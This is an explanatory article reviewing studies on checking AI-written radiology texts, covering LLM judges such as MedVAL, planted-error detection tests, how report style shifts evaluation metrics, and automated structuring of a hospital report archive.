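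LLM judges can handle plain language, but their false alarms then create more work for radiologists. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 50 contain a significant error and 950 only harmless changes. At the rates Lu and colleagues measured, GPT-5.1 would flag 49 of the 50 bad rewrites and 546 of the good ones, leaving a radiologist almost 600 texts to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag 46 bad ones and 152 good ones, leaving about 200. The number of false alarms could be higher in practice, because a rewrite for patients changes nearly every sentence, whereas the harmless changes in ReEvalMed are mostly small.

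ReXVal also has a different mix of errors from good rewrites. Its candidate reports describe other patients, so they contain whole findings that don't belong. Good rewrites have few errors, and many of those are omissions or slight shifts in severity or certainty. The judges are weakest on reports like these. On RadEval, most of the judges that Bologna and colleagues tested overcounted errors in reports that had fewer than six, and on planted errors they missed omissions.

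RadFact, another LLM-based score that Lu and colleagues tested, suits rewrites better in principle. It checks whether each statement in one text is supported by the other, in both directions. Checking a rewrite against the source report would find hallucinations, and checking the source report against the rewrite would find omissions. On ReEvalMed, RadFact flagged 80% of the significant errors and accepted 56% of the harmless changes. With rewrites for patients, it would also tend to flag helpful explanations of medical terms, because they have no support in the source report.

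## Grading the risk of each rewrite: the MedVAL study

A hospital that checks AI rewrites has to decide whether to send each one, have a doctor read it first, or throw it away, and a count of errors isn't enough to decide. In 2025 a team at Stanford University built an LLM judge for this decision, called MedVAL ("medical text validator"). It compares a text with its source, so nobody has to write a reference report. To test it, Aali, Bikia and colleagues had 12 physicians grade 840 AI-written texts for risk (*Expert-level validation of AI-generated medical text with scalable language models*, 2025). The texts included 190 radiology impressions simplified for patients.

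A journal version followed in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, according to *MedVAL-Bench*, the public release of the graded texts (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026). The journal version's title begins "Toward expert-level", which fits the evidence better than the original wording.

### Four levels, each with an action

The impressions came from a Boston hospital and covered X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammography. A language model rewrote each one using the one-line instruction "Create a simplified, patient-friendly version of the input." Four radiologists and a radiology resident graded the rewrites. They also graded 190 impressions that a model had written from the findings of chest X-ray reports. Internal medicine doctors graded the other 460 texts, which included answers to questions about medicines and Spanish translations of hospital notes.

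Each physician saw the source and the AI text side by side, listed the errors, and chose one of four levels:

| Level | Risk | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Safe | Expert review not required |
| 2 | Low | Acceptable | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | Potentially unsafe | Expert review required |
| 4 | High | Unsafe | Expert rewrite required |

Level 2 covers subtle inconsistencies that are unlikely to influence a decision. Level 3 inconsistencies could plausibly affect how somebody interprets the text or acts on it, and Level 4 inconsistencies could lead to a wrong or unsafe clinical decision. The pass/fail rule that He and colleagues used would fail a rewrite for either a stray "left" or an invented cancer. On the MedVAL scale, the stray word would probably get a 1 or a 2 and the cancer a 4.

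The team wrote the scale for all kinds of medical text, and it fits letters to patients less well than notes for doctors. A rewrite may frighten a patient for a weekend without changing any clinical decision, because the doctor works from the original report. Someone applying the definitions strictly could grade that rewrite a 2.

The physicians sorted errors into ten named types and a category for anything else:

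- Hallucinations: a fabricated claim, a misleading justification, a misidentified detail, a comparison that the source doesn't support, or a diagnosis or follow-up that the source doesn't suggest
- Omissions: a missing claim, a missing comparison over time, or missing context
- Certainty misalignments: overstated or understated intensity

"Intensity" here means urgency, severity or confidence. The category therefore covers changes in certainty, which the six error types in ReXVal did not. But it also covers changes in severity, so readers can't tell from a count of overstated intensity whether the software exaggerated the size of tumours or the certainty of the findings about them.

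### One sentence too many

In one published example, the source is the impression of a chest CT scan. The patient has air trapping, which means some air stays in the lungs when they breathe out. The table shows the source beside the rewrite.

| Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Hazy areas have resolved | "some of the cloudy areas in your lungs have cleared up" |
| "Extensive persistent air trapping", slightly better | "some trapped air", a little better |
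| "probably asthma" | "you might have asthma or another breathing condition" |
| No evidence of respiratory bronchiolitis–interstitial lung disease, a condition linked to smoking | No sign of "a more serious lung disease like interstitial lung disease" |
| (nothing) | "we may need to monitor for signs of respiratory infections in the future" |

The rewrite reads well and sounds like a considerate doctor. But the physician graded it Level 3, moderate risk, because its last sentence mentions infections and monitoring, which are not in the source. A patient could reasonably wait for an appointment that nobody has planned, or wonder what the doctors suspect.

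The physician listed no other error, although "extensive" had become "some" and "probably" had become "might". Either change would have made the rewrite fail under He and colleagues' rule. The rewrite also rules out more than the radiologist did, since the source excludes one type of interstitial lung disease and the patient may read the rewrite as excluding them all. The list is short because physicians were told to record an error only if it affected clinical understanding, decision-making or safety, and this physician evidently thought the softer wording did not.

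*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which concerns plain-language documents for cancer patients, argues that such texts need explanatory additions and that counting each one as an error underestimates their quality. This is true of a sentence explaining what asthma is. But the sentence about infections explains nothing in the scan and hints at a change in the patient's care, so it deserves its grade even if a checker allows explanations.

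### How far the physicians agreed

More than one physician graded 15 texts from each of the six tasks, 90 in all. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.848 overall and 0.872 for the simplified impressions. It was lowest, at 0.560, for patients' questions that a model had cut to 15 words or fewer, perhaps because doctors differ over which details can be left out of a short question.

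These values are far higher than those from most studies of rewritten reports. The three surgeons who graded GPT-5's shoulder reports for Erdem and colleagues, for example, had an alpha close to zero. But alpha tends to be higher when the grades are spread out, and nearly all of the surgeons' scores were 4 or 5, whereas the Stanford texts ranged from harmless to dangerous. Physicians also agree more easily that an invented pneumonia is dangerous than on whether a vague phrase deserves a 4 or a 5.

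One of the instructions may also have increased agreement. It allowed physicians to "reassign, revise, add, or remove errors", which makes most sense if they started from a draft list. Two physicians who began with the same draft would tend to agree more. The paper describes no such list, so this is only a possibility.

For the choice between safe (Levels 1 and 2) and unsafe (Levels 3 and 4), alpha fell to 0.754. A disagreement between Levels 2 and 3 counts as complete here, though it is small on the four-level scale. It is also the disagreement that matters most to a hospital, because it decides whether a doctor must read the text. The other 750 texts each had one grader, so a checker that "disagrees with physicians" may often be disagreeing with one physician whom a colleague would have corrected.

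### Errors made to order

The team needed enough texts with serious errors, which good models rarely produce, so it used error injection. For each text, the software picked one of the four risk levels at random and added a matching instruction to the prompt. For Level 4, the model had to include inconsistencies that could lead to unsafe clinical decisions. About three quarters of the prompts asked for errors of some kind, and the physicians didn't know which prompts these were.

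The model did not always follow its instructions. If it had, physicians would have put about 25% of the texts at each level, but they put 36.7% at Level 1, 18.9% at Level 2, 18.6% at Level 3 and 25.8% at Level 4. Some planted errors were evidently too slight to matter, and some texts probably contain errors that the model was not told to make.

The physicians graded 71 of the 190 simplified impressions (37%) as unsafe. This is not the rate at which AI normally produces unsafe rewrites, because a model was told to insert inconsistencies. The mix of errors is not representative either, because making something up may well be the easiest way for a model to follow that instruction. When radiologists checked the uncorrupted rewrites in the Munich cancer trial, they found slightly more omissions than factual errors and very few inappropriate additions.

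Researchers can't calculate the natural rate from the public dataset either. The dataset contains each source, AI text, error list and grade, but no column records which instruction produced the text, so researchers would have to guess which texts were written without a request for errors.

### Training the checker

Many medical LLM judges are trained on errors that physicians have labelled, and these labels are expensive. Aali and colleagues trained theirs without physician labels. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a teacher for smaller models and for further training of GPT-4o itself.

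GPT-4o first produced two versions of a text from the same source. One was clean, and the other was corrupted to a randomly chosen degree, δ. The four risk levels correspond to a δ of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Where a human-written text existed, it served as the clean version. GPT-4o then compared each version with the source and graded it on the same scale. Call its grade for the clean text c and its grade for the corrupted text k. The consistency score is

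consistency = 1 − [c² + (k − δ)² + (k − c − δ)²] / 6

The first term in the brackets grows if GPT-4o finds errors in the clean text. The second grows if its grade for the corrupted text differs from the level requested. The third compares the gap between the two grades with the intended gap. The total is at most 6, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt asked for a Level 3 corruption, so δ is 2/3. GPT-4o grades the clean text Level 1 (c = 0) but the corrupted text only Level 2 (k = 1/3). The score is

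1 − [0 + 1/9 + 1/9] / 6 = 0.96

If GPT-4o detected no errors and graded the corrupted text Level 1 as well, k would be 0 and the score would be 1 − [0 + 4/9 + 4/9] / 6, or 0.85.

The team kept only pairs that scored at least 0.9. A pair can meet this cut-off even if GPT-4o's grade is one level away from the level requested, as in the first calculation. The model is then trained on GPT-4o's grade rather than the requested level, so the pair in that calculation would teach it to call the corrupted text Level 2, which would be wrong if the planted error really was dangerous.

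Filtering left 1,131 of 2,000 examples. Training on these instead of the full set raised the weakest student's F1 on the four-level task from 0.334 to 0.429. That student was Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. For Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, F1 rose only from 0.511 to 0.527.

If GPT-4o inserts a dangerous error and then fails to detect it, the pair scores badly and the filter removes it. The students therefore learn mostly from errors that GPT-4o can already detect. They may still learn to grade those errors better, but the procedure doesn't train them to detect errors that GPT-4o misses.

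The students were trained on simplified findings from chest X-rays in the Indiana collection, then tested on a similar task that was not part of their training, simplified impressions from another hospital and several types of scan. This is a reasonable test of whether the training carries over.

### Results on four levels

The table shows F1 scores before and after training, measured against the physicians' grades. A dash means the team tested the model only without training.

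| Model | All tasks: before | All tasks: after | Simplified impressions: before | Simplified impressions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.474 | 0.540 | 0.503 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.428 | 0.527 | 0.390 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.259 | 0.465 | 0.225 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.128 | 0.429 | 0.096 | 0.429 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | – | 0.583 | – |
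| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.480 | – | 0.496 | – |

Training helped the small models most. After training, Qwen3-4B, which the team released as MedVAL-4B, outperformed the untrained Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than 15 times its size. A hospital could run MedVAL-4B on its own computers without sending patients' reports elsewhere. The gains for the larger commercial models were not statistically significant, so GPT-4o may have improved little from training on its own outputs.

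An F1 near 0.6 doesn't show how large the grading errors were, because the measure counts a text graded 2 instead of 1 as just as wrong as one graded 1 instead of 4. In one published example, untrained GPT-4o made a serious error. The findings of a chest X-ray include "no focal air space opacity to suggest a pneumonia", but the AI-written impression contains "Suggestive of pneumonia." The physician graded the impression Level 4, while untrained GPT-4o graded it Level 2 and objected to a different sentence, which was correct. After training, GPT-4o graded it Level 4 and listed the same two errors as the physician: the false pneumonia and the wrong location for hardened blood vessels. The team chose its examples from cases that training had corrected.

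Other researchers already use MedVAL to evaluate AI-written clinical text. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) reports the percentage of outputs that MedVAL grades as risk-free as one of its two scores. That percentage depends entirely on the line between Levels 1 and 2, where a physician and MedVAL can easily disagree over minor details. A comparison of two systems could therefore reflect which wording MedVAL grades more favorably.

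### How many unsafe texts get through?

Aali and colleagues report that untrained GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.835 and a specificity of 0.861 when classifying texts as safe or unsafe. In a safety check, sensitivity usually means the share of dangerous cases that the test catches. By that definition, GPT-4o would miss 16 or 17 of every 100 unsafe texts before training and about 21 after it, because its sensitivity falls to 0.792.

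But the paper's own numbers fit only if "sensitivity" refers to the safe texts. Accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each group, and the physicians graded 55.6% of the texts safe and 44.4% unsafe. Untrained Qwen3-4B has a sensitivity of 0.858 and a specificity of 0.643. If sensitivity is the share of safe texts that it passed, its accuracy should be

0.556 × 0.858 + 0.444 × 0.643 = 0.763

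The published accuracy is 0.762, but it would be 0.738 if the groups were swapped. The other models' figures support the same conclusion, so the specificity column gives the share of unsafe texts caught. GPT-4o missed about 14 in 100 unsafe texts before training and 9 in 100 after it.

| Checker | Unsafe texts missed, per 100 | Safe texts flagged, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 13.9 | 16.5 |
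| GPT-4o, trained | 9.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini, untrained | 19.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained | 16.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 35.7 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained (MedVAL-4B) | 24.8 | 16.1 |
| Trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini combined | 18.5 | 12.6 |

A hospital that chose a checker by F1 and accuracy would pick the combined version in the last row, which has the best of both in the study (its F1 is 0.864) but misses twice as many unsafe texts as trained GPT-4o alone. Its F1 is high because that score also takes safe texts as the target, so a checker scores higher by letting them through. MedVAL-4B, the version that a hospital can run itself, misses a quarter of the unsafe texts, which is too many for it to work unsupervised.

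These rates cover all six tasks, and the rate for simplified impressions alone could be higher or lower. They also combine Levels 3 and 4, so they don't separate missing an unwanted remark about infections from the more serious error of missing a false mention of cancer.

Aali and colleagues argue that their checker comes close to an expert. In a statistical test on the 90 texts with several graders, it was no more than a set margin worse than a single physician. They also compare the physicians' alpha of 0.754 with the checkers' F1 and accuracy of over 0.80, but concede that these are different measures. This comparison proves little, since alpha corrects for chance agreement and accuracy doesn't. The test on 90 texts is better evidence, though only 15 of those texts were simplified impressions.

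### Why the older metrics did so badly

Aali and colleagues also compared several automatic scores with the physicians' risk grades. The table gives the strength of Pearson's r for each.

| Score | Correlation with physicians' grades |
|---|---|
| MedVAL (Qwen3-4B) | 0.83 |
| MedVAL (GPT-4o) | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.68 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.14 |

The correlations in the table cover only the 190 impressions that a model wrote from chest X-ray findings, so none of them concerns a text written for patients. The table excludes the simplified impressions because they have no human-written reference for the older metrics to use. Writing impressions from findings was also one of the tasks on which the MedVAL models had trained.

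The three lowest-scoring metrics, ROUGE-L, RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, were at a disadvantage to MedVAL. The physicians and MedVAL both graded each text against the source findings, while these three metrics measured its similarity to the radiologist's own impression. In an example from the dataset, the findings report no fluid, no collapsed lung and a normal heart, and the radiologist's impression is "No acute cardiopulmonary findings." An AI impression that read "No pleural effusion. Heart size normal." would be faithful to the findings but share only the word "no" with the radiologist's impression.

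In ReXVal, where the radiologists counted errors against the same reference that the metrics used, BERTScore reached a Kendall's tau of 0.50. Tau and r are different statistics, but the missing source probably accounts for much of the fall from 0.50 to 0.14. AlignScore's performance supports this reading. AlignScore estimates whether one text backs up another and needs no reference. It had no medical training, yet it did far better than RadGraph F1, which was built for radiology.

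So the test shows that a score must use the source to predict how physicians will judge a text against it. It doesn't show that MedVAL's training accounts for the whole difference between 0.14 and 0.83. The team could have separated the effects of source access and training by running BERTScore on the source or reporting the correlation for untrained GPT-4o. The four-level results for this task suggest that the training added less than the table implies, since Llama 3.3 70B without MedVAL's training had a higher F1 (0.633) than GPT-4o with it (0.564).

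A hospital could not use the older metrics as Aali and colleagues applied them, because they need a reference version of each rewrite, and nobody at a hospital writes one. It would probably also get a correlation lower than 0.83 from MedVAL. A quarter of the test texts were at Level 4, and correlations tend to shrink when nearly all the texts are good, as a hospital's probably are.

### Two models that missed planted errors

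*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, a June 2026 study, reports much worse results for LLMs as checkers. A team from Munich and Basel took 256 real reports (104 CT, 104 MRI and 48 X-ray). A radiologist and a senior trainee made four copies of each and planted a different type of error in each copy, which gave 1,024 faulty reports. Two other radiologists confirmed that the errors were plausible and could have clinical consequences. The team then gave each model one report at a time and asked it to detect whether there was an error and identify the type. The models had no training for the task, examples or specially tuned prompt.

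GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the reports and Llama 3.3 70B 54.0%. Adding up the results for the three kinds of scan gives these detection rates:

| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion moves from the right frontal lobe of the brain to the left | 68% | 52% |
| Physical impossibility | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | A "stable" lung cancer becomes "progressive" | 79% | 67% |
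| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent CT scan after a normal chest X-ray | 78% | 66% |

The true detection rates may be lower because every report contained an error, so any "yes" counted as a success, even if the model had flagged something else. When GPT-4.1 flagged an MRI report that contained a physical impossibility, it named the correct error type only 26% of the time. GPT-4.1 both flagged the report and named the correct type in 48.2% of reports, and Llama did so in 36.0%.

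The design also does not measure false alarms. A program that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%, and one that tossed a coin would have scored about 50%, not far below Llama.

The team concludes that LLMs lack medical reasoning because they miss statements that any trainee would reject. The weak result on impossibilities gives some support to this. But "metal calcifications" is an odd test, because calcium is a metal and a model could take the phrase for clumsy wording. Also, no radiologist read the reports blind. For comparison, the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier test with 200 reports in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the planted errors, other radiologists and trainees 80.0%, and GPT-4 82.7%. Some of those errors were spelling mistakes, which are easier to spot.

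### A source to compare, or only one report

GPT-4o caught 86% of the unsafe texts in the Stanford study, while the newer GPT-4.1 flagged two thirds of the faulty reports in the other study. Neither model had been trained for its task, so training can't explain the difference between these results.

The most likely cause is that MedVAL has the original to compare with the text, while GPT-4.1 had only one report. MedVAL can find a lesion on the wrong side by comparing two sentences. If a single report mentions the side only once, nothing in the text reveals the mistake, and even an expert radiologist would need the images. GPT-4.1 did better on contradictions between findings and diagnosis, which can be detected from the report alone.

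Aali and colleagues may have seen the same effect in their own work. They tested their trained GPT-4o on MEDEC, a benchmark in which a model has to find errors in a clinical note without a source. Its accuracy was 63.3%, up from 58.0% without training. When sorting texts into safe and unsafe, its accuracy was about 84%. The errors in MEDEC may be harder to find, but the drop is large.

The planted errors differed as well. In the Stanford study, a language model wrote them, sometimes as whole new claims, and was instructed to make half of them at least moderately risky. The doctors in Munich and Basel could change just one word in a long report. The prompts also differed. Aali and colleagues gave even their untrained models a list of defined error types and a description of each risk level.

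Better instructions can help a model that has no source. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with prompts that were written for radiology and told it to reason step by step. The model detected 83% to 94% of the errors, depending on the set of reports, and matched the radiologists.

Training can help even more. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a model with 15 million parameters, trained on reports of whole-body cancer scans. On reports with planted errors, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faulty and sound reports) of 94.4% and wrongly flagged 5.8% of sound reports. It outperformed general models about a thousand times its size. However, software planted the errors, and a small model may learn the patterns in that software's errors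 more than it learns medicine.

A different kind of training uses physicians' own scores. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges grade answers to diagnostic cases, a task that doesn't involve rewrites. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often disagreed with physicians and with one another, and their average scores on one set of cases differed by up to 17 percentage points. The team then trained a smaller open model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points. Putting scored examples in the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

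Risk grades in MedVAL depend partly on local judgment. Aali and colleagues' models learned to grade moderate risk as GPT-4o does. A hospital that wants the checker to match its own radiologists' judgment would probably need them to grade a few dozen rewrites, then train the checker on those grades.

### When errors are rare

Nearly half of the texts in the Stanford test were unsafe and all the reports in the Munich and Basel test were faulty, but in a hospital most texts are sound. In the earlier example of 1,000 rewrites with 50 bad ones, trained GPT-4o would flag about 45 of the bad ones and 198 good ones, so fewer than one in five flagged rewrites would be bad.

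Results from real reports are no better. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 reports without planted errors. With a single prompt, it flagged 191 reports, and doctors confirmed errors in 12. The team then used a cheaper model to extract the findings and impression, and added a separate step in which o3 rechecked the errors it had flagged. These changes cut the number of flagged reports to 88, with 14 confirmed errors. The doctors read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors o3 missed.

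The extra steps removed alarms about dates and headings. Two radiologists examined a sample of the remaining false alarms and found that 53% were triggered by rewording that kept the original meaning. Rewrites for patients often contain such rewording.

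## Rewrites in another reporting style that keep the diagnosis

A radiologist who sees nothing wrong on a chest X-ray can write "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality" or describe the lungs, heart and bones one by one. The diagnosis is the same, but automatic metrics usually compare an AI-written report with a single reference report, so the score may depend on the reference's style. To measure this effect, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, had a language model rewrite radiologists' reports in other styles and asked clinicians whether the rewrites kept the diagnosis.

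These rewrites keep the technical vocabulary and are not meant for patients. But the clinicians still had to decide which changes in wording also change the medical content, as do those who check plain-language versions.

### Eight habits of style

With a radiologist's guidance, the team listed eight ways in which reports on the same X-ray can differ.

| Habit | One style | Another style |
|---|---|---|
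| Structure | A heading for each body part | Continuous prose |
| Section | Comparison with earlier scans in the findings | The same comparison in the impression |
| Completeness | Every normal and abnormal finding | Mainly the key abnormalities |
| Anatomical detail | A nodule in the "right upper lobe anterior segment" | "Right lung pulmonary nodule" |
| Measurements | "Cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" | "Mild cardiomegaly" |
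| Terminology | "Cardiomegaly" | "Enlarged cardiac silhouette" |
| Hedging | "worrisome for" | "concerning for" |
| Negation | "No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." | "Pleural spaces are clear." |

The rewriting method, REREF, uses OpenAI's o3 in two steps. The first step rewrites the findings and impression in the requested style. The second compares the result with the original and rejects it if the medical meaning has changed or the style is wrong. It also identifies requests that could only be met by inventing information, such as adding measurements to a report that has none. After a rejection, the first step is repeated, up to a total of five attempts.

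Some of the examples in the instructions are doubtful. One rewrites "unchanged" as "normal" when describing the outlines of the heart and the centre of the chest, but an enlarged heart can stay unchanged for years. Another rewrites "query pneumonia" as "suggestive of pneumonia", which many doctors would read as more certain. The checking call received the same examples, which could have led it to accept similar shifts.

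### What the radiologists counted as equivalent

Thirteen board-certified radiologists judged 480 pairs, each an original report and its rewrite. The sample had 40 pairs for each of 12 style changes, drawn equally from four collections of chest X-ray reports. Two radiologists rated each pair. If they disagreed, a third gave an independent rating, and if all three differed, a fourth read their reasons and decided.

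| Rating | Meaning in the radiologists' guide | Example in the guide | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same findings, conclusions and decisions | A measurement becomes "moderate" | 429 (89.4%) |
| Minor discrepancy | A doctor might notice the difference, but it is unlikely to change care | "Mild" becomes "mild-to-moderate" | 45 (9.4%) |
| Major discrepancy | The difference could lead to other clinical decisions | A "small" effusion becomes "large" | 6 (1.2%) |

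Jeong and colleagues report that 98.8% of the rewrites preserved the clinical interpretation, a figure that combines the first two rows, "equivalent" and "minor discrepancy". The paper's main text describes a minor discrepancy as a difference in style, terminology or level of detail, but the guide uses almost the same words for "equivalent". In the guide, a minor discrepancy can be a change in content, such as a slight severity shift, a missing incidental finding or an extra possible diagnosis. The change from "mild" to "mild-to-moderate" would fail under the pass/fail rule of He and colleagues. So 98.8% is the share of rewrites that should leave the patient's care unchanged. The share rated "equivalent", 89.4%, is closer to a measure of fidelity.

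Even "equivalent" is more lenient than the San Diego rule, because it allows a report to leave out normal findings and exact locations. This suits a doctor who needs to make a decision today, but may be less suitable for a surgeon, or for a radiologist who has to find the same nodule next year.

Rewrites that changed anatomical detail or removed measurements received more "minor" ratings than other kinds. The radiologists often explained that one version was slightly more specific about a location but that the difference would not affect care. As the team points out, these rewrites were supposed to change the level of detail, but the vaguer version still gives the reader less information.

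The first two radiologists gave different ratings to 151 pairs. Two different ratings can't both be "equivalent", so at least one radiologist saw a discrepancy in at least 31% of the pairs. The final labels, decided by majority vote, show a discrepancy in only 10.6%. A majority vote discards a discrepancy that only one radiologist saw, whether that radiologist was too strict or noticed something the others missed.

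The guide may also have encouraged leniency, because it told the radiologists that the rewrites were intended to be clinically equivalent and that their ratings would help validate them. There were only six major discrepancies, so their rate is also uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 2.7%).

### Scores that moved although the diagnosis had not

The team then used the rewrites as reference reports. Nine AI systems had each written findings for X-rays from the four collections, giving 36 combinations of system and collection. The team kept these findings the same and changed only the style of the reference reports.

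The metrics have different scales, so the team divided each change in average score by the metric's standard deviation across the 36 combinations. A change of 1 is therefore as large as a typical difference between combinations. For each style change, the team calculated the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the 36 results. The table includes RaTEScore, which compares medical terms and allows for synonyms.

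| Metric | Average range across style changes | Largest range |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| RaTEScore | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| RadCliQ | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |

These ranges measure how unevenly a change of style affects the systems' scores. If every system's score fell by the same amount, the range would be zero, however large the fall. The average scores sometimes moved by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations, for example when the reference gained headings (RadCliQ) or more anatomical detail (RadGraph F1).

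CRIMSON, an LLM judge, was the steadiest metric. Its scores changed most when the reference was cut down to the main abnormalities or when statements moved between sections. The second effect is partly a product of the experiment, because the metrics scored only the findings section and could not distinguish a statement moved to the impression from a deleted one.

CRIMSON's steadiness also has a drawback, because it comes partly from ignoring normal findings. Steadiness alone doesn't make a metric useful, since a metric that gave every report the same score would also be steady.

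GREEN does count normal findings, and one case shows how much their wording can affect the score. An AI system had missed a stable granuloma, usually a harmless scar, in the left lung but correctly reported normal findings. Against the original reference, its report scored 0.833, which is what GREEN's formula gives for five matched findings and one significant error. Against a shorter reference that summarised the normal findings, the same report scored 0, because GREEN no longer matched any findings. Neither score seems right, because the first gives a lot of credit for routine statements and the second is what a report with nothing correct in it would get.

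### When a change of style changes the winner

Changing the style of the reference reports could change how AI systems rank, because the systems also write in different styles and their scores may not shift equally. On one collection, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal", which covers the heart and the centre of the chest together, in 59.6% of its reports, while Google's MedGemma used it in 0.7%. When separate statements about these areas in the references were merged into one, MedVersa's RadCliQ score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's worsened by 0.13.

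On MIMIC-CXR, the systems Libra and CheXOne ranked first and third under RadCliQ. After the team condensed the normal findings in the reference reports, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. Across all 12 style changes, CheXOne was significantly better than Libra in six, Libra was significantly better in two, and the difference was not significant in the other four.

Most comparisons were less sensitive to style. There were 144, counting each pair of systems once per collection. With RadCliQ, a typical style change reversed the order of the two systems and changed the statistical conclusion in 7.0% of comparisons, or about ten. The figure was 7.6% with RadGraph F1 and 4.7% with RaTEScore, and such reversals were rare with CRIMSON. But a hospital choosing between two good systems could end up with the one whose style happens to match the references. Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring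 against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary.

### Harmless rewrites that score below harmful ones

A metric can mark down a harmless rewrite or fail to detect a harmful one, as the pairs of chest reports in ReEvalMed suggested. Other researchers have compared both kinds of rewrite in reports on other types of scan.

In *AgentsEval*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 chest CT reports to varying degrees. One version changed the wording heavily but was meant to keep every fact. Another contradicted about 90% of the statements but kept much of the wording. On the findings sections, the contradictory version scored much higher on BLEU (39.7 against 8.0) and slightly higher on BERTScore (92.2 against 89.2). The team's own LLM-based score correctly ranked the faithful version higher (96.5 against 10.6).

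The paper does not describe any check of these rewrites by clinicians, and it is not obvious which changes are harmless and which are harmful. The team counts changing "tiny lesion" to "small lesion" as a mild change of meaning, but Jeong's radiologists could have judged the two phrases equivalent.

*Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), a study of lower back MRI reports, had the same difficulty. It found that BERTScore fell by 11.5% after superficial changes in structure, but by only 6.6% when a negation was reversed and 5.3% when a finding moved to the wrong level of the spine. However, its example of a harmless paraphrase changes "disc bulge" to "disc protrusion", and spine specialists use "protrusion" for a type of herniation and "bulge" for something milder. The team itself treats swapping "herniation" and "bulge" as a serious error, along with swapping "stenosis" and "narrowing",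 which mean nearly the same thing. These examples affect the study's results for paraphrases and terminology, but not the three figures above.

Comparing individual findings can make a score less sensitive to style. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to split both reports into single-finding sentences and pair those that agree. Two sentences that can't both be true, such as "effusion" and "no effusion", cannot be paired. The team tested this on 2,448 reports, each in five versions. The first was a faithful paraphrase. The next three turned one, two and then all abnormal findings into normal ones, and the last reversed every sentence. A good score should fall at each step. RadSEM's did so for 81.9% of the reports, compared with 22.4% for RaTEScore, 5.3% for GREEN and 2.5% for ROUGE-L.

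That test favours RadSEM, because the errors were reversals of single findings, which RadSEM checks for, and because GPT-5 also helped to write the altered reports. Still, the ban on contradictory pairs addresses a weakness that remains when a language model is simply asked for a similarity score. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) describes a small experiment in which models rated the similarity of pairs of reports out of 10. Even Llama 3.1, which did best, tended to give high scores to reports that differed by one negation.

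### Two million reports moved into templates

Changing the style of reports can also make them easier for researchers to search. Hospitals hold millions of free-text reports, and software can sort their contents into templates with fixed fields. Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, did this for a whole archive at the Technical University of Munich. They ran gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the hospital's own hardware. The model structured 2,111,530 reports, 96.5% of those eligible, at 1,258 an hour on one graphics processor. Nobody checked the results before they entered the new archive.

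For each report, the model first chose from 150 templates and then filled in the fields, writing "not mentioned" where the report had no information. Choosing templates was the weaker step. Two radiologists had labelled 914 reports with the right templates, and the model chose an appropriate set for 82.3% of all the reports and 54.1% of those that covered several body regions.

Five radiology residents then checked the templates that the model had filled in for 920 German reports. They corrected each field against the source and flagged any content that the source did not support. All 920 reports had a template that the residents considered appropriate, so the results don't cover reports put into the wrong template.

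| | X-ray | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Reports corrected | 513 | 407 |
| Fields left unchanged | 83.7% | 92.0% |
| Reports with no change in any field | 7.6% | 25.6% |
| Reports with unsupported content | 5 (1.0%) | 6 (1.5%) |

The hallucination rates are low, as expected when the model only has to move text. But the residents changed something in 777 of the 920 reports, or 84%. The study gives no count of the edits that mattered medically. The residents also started from the model's version, and people who correct a plausible draft tend to keep text they wouldn't have written themselves.

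### Reviewing 276 reports to catch 11

The team also calculated a similarity score for each report. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the score measured how similar two lists were. All 11 reports with unsupported content scored in the lowest 30% for their type of scan. Puttkammer and colleagues conclude that human reviewers could use such a score to find the reports that need their attention.

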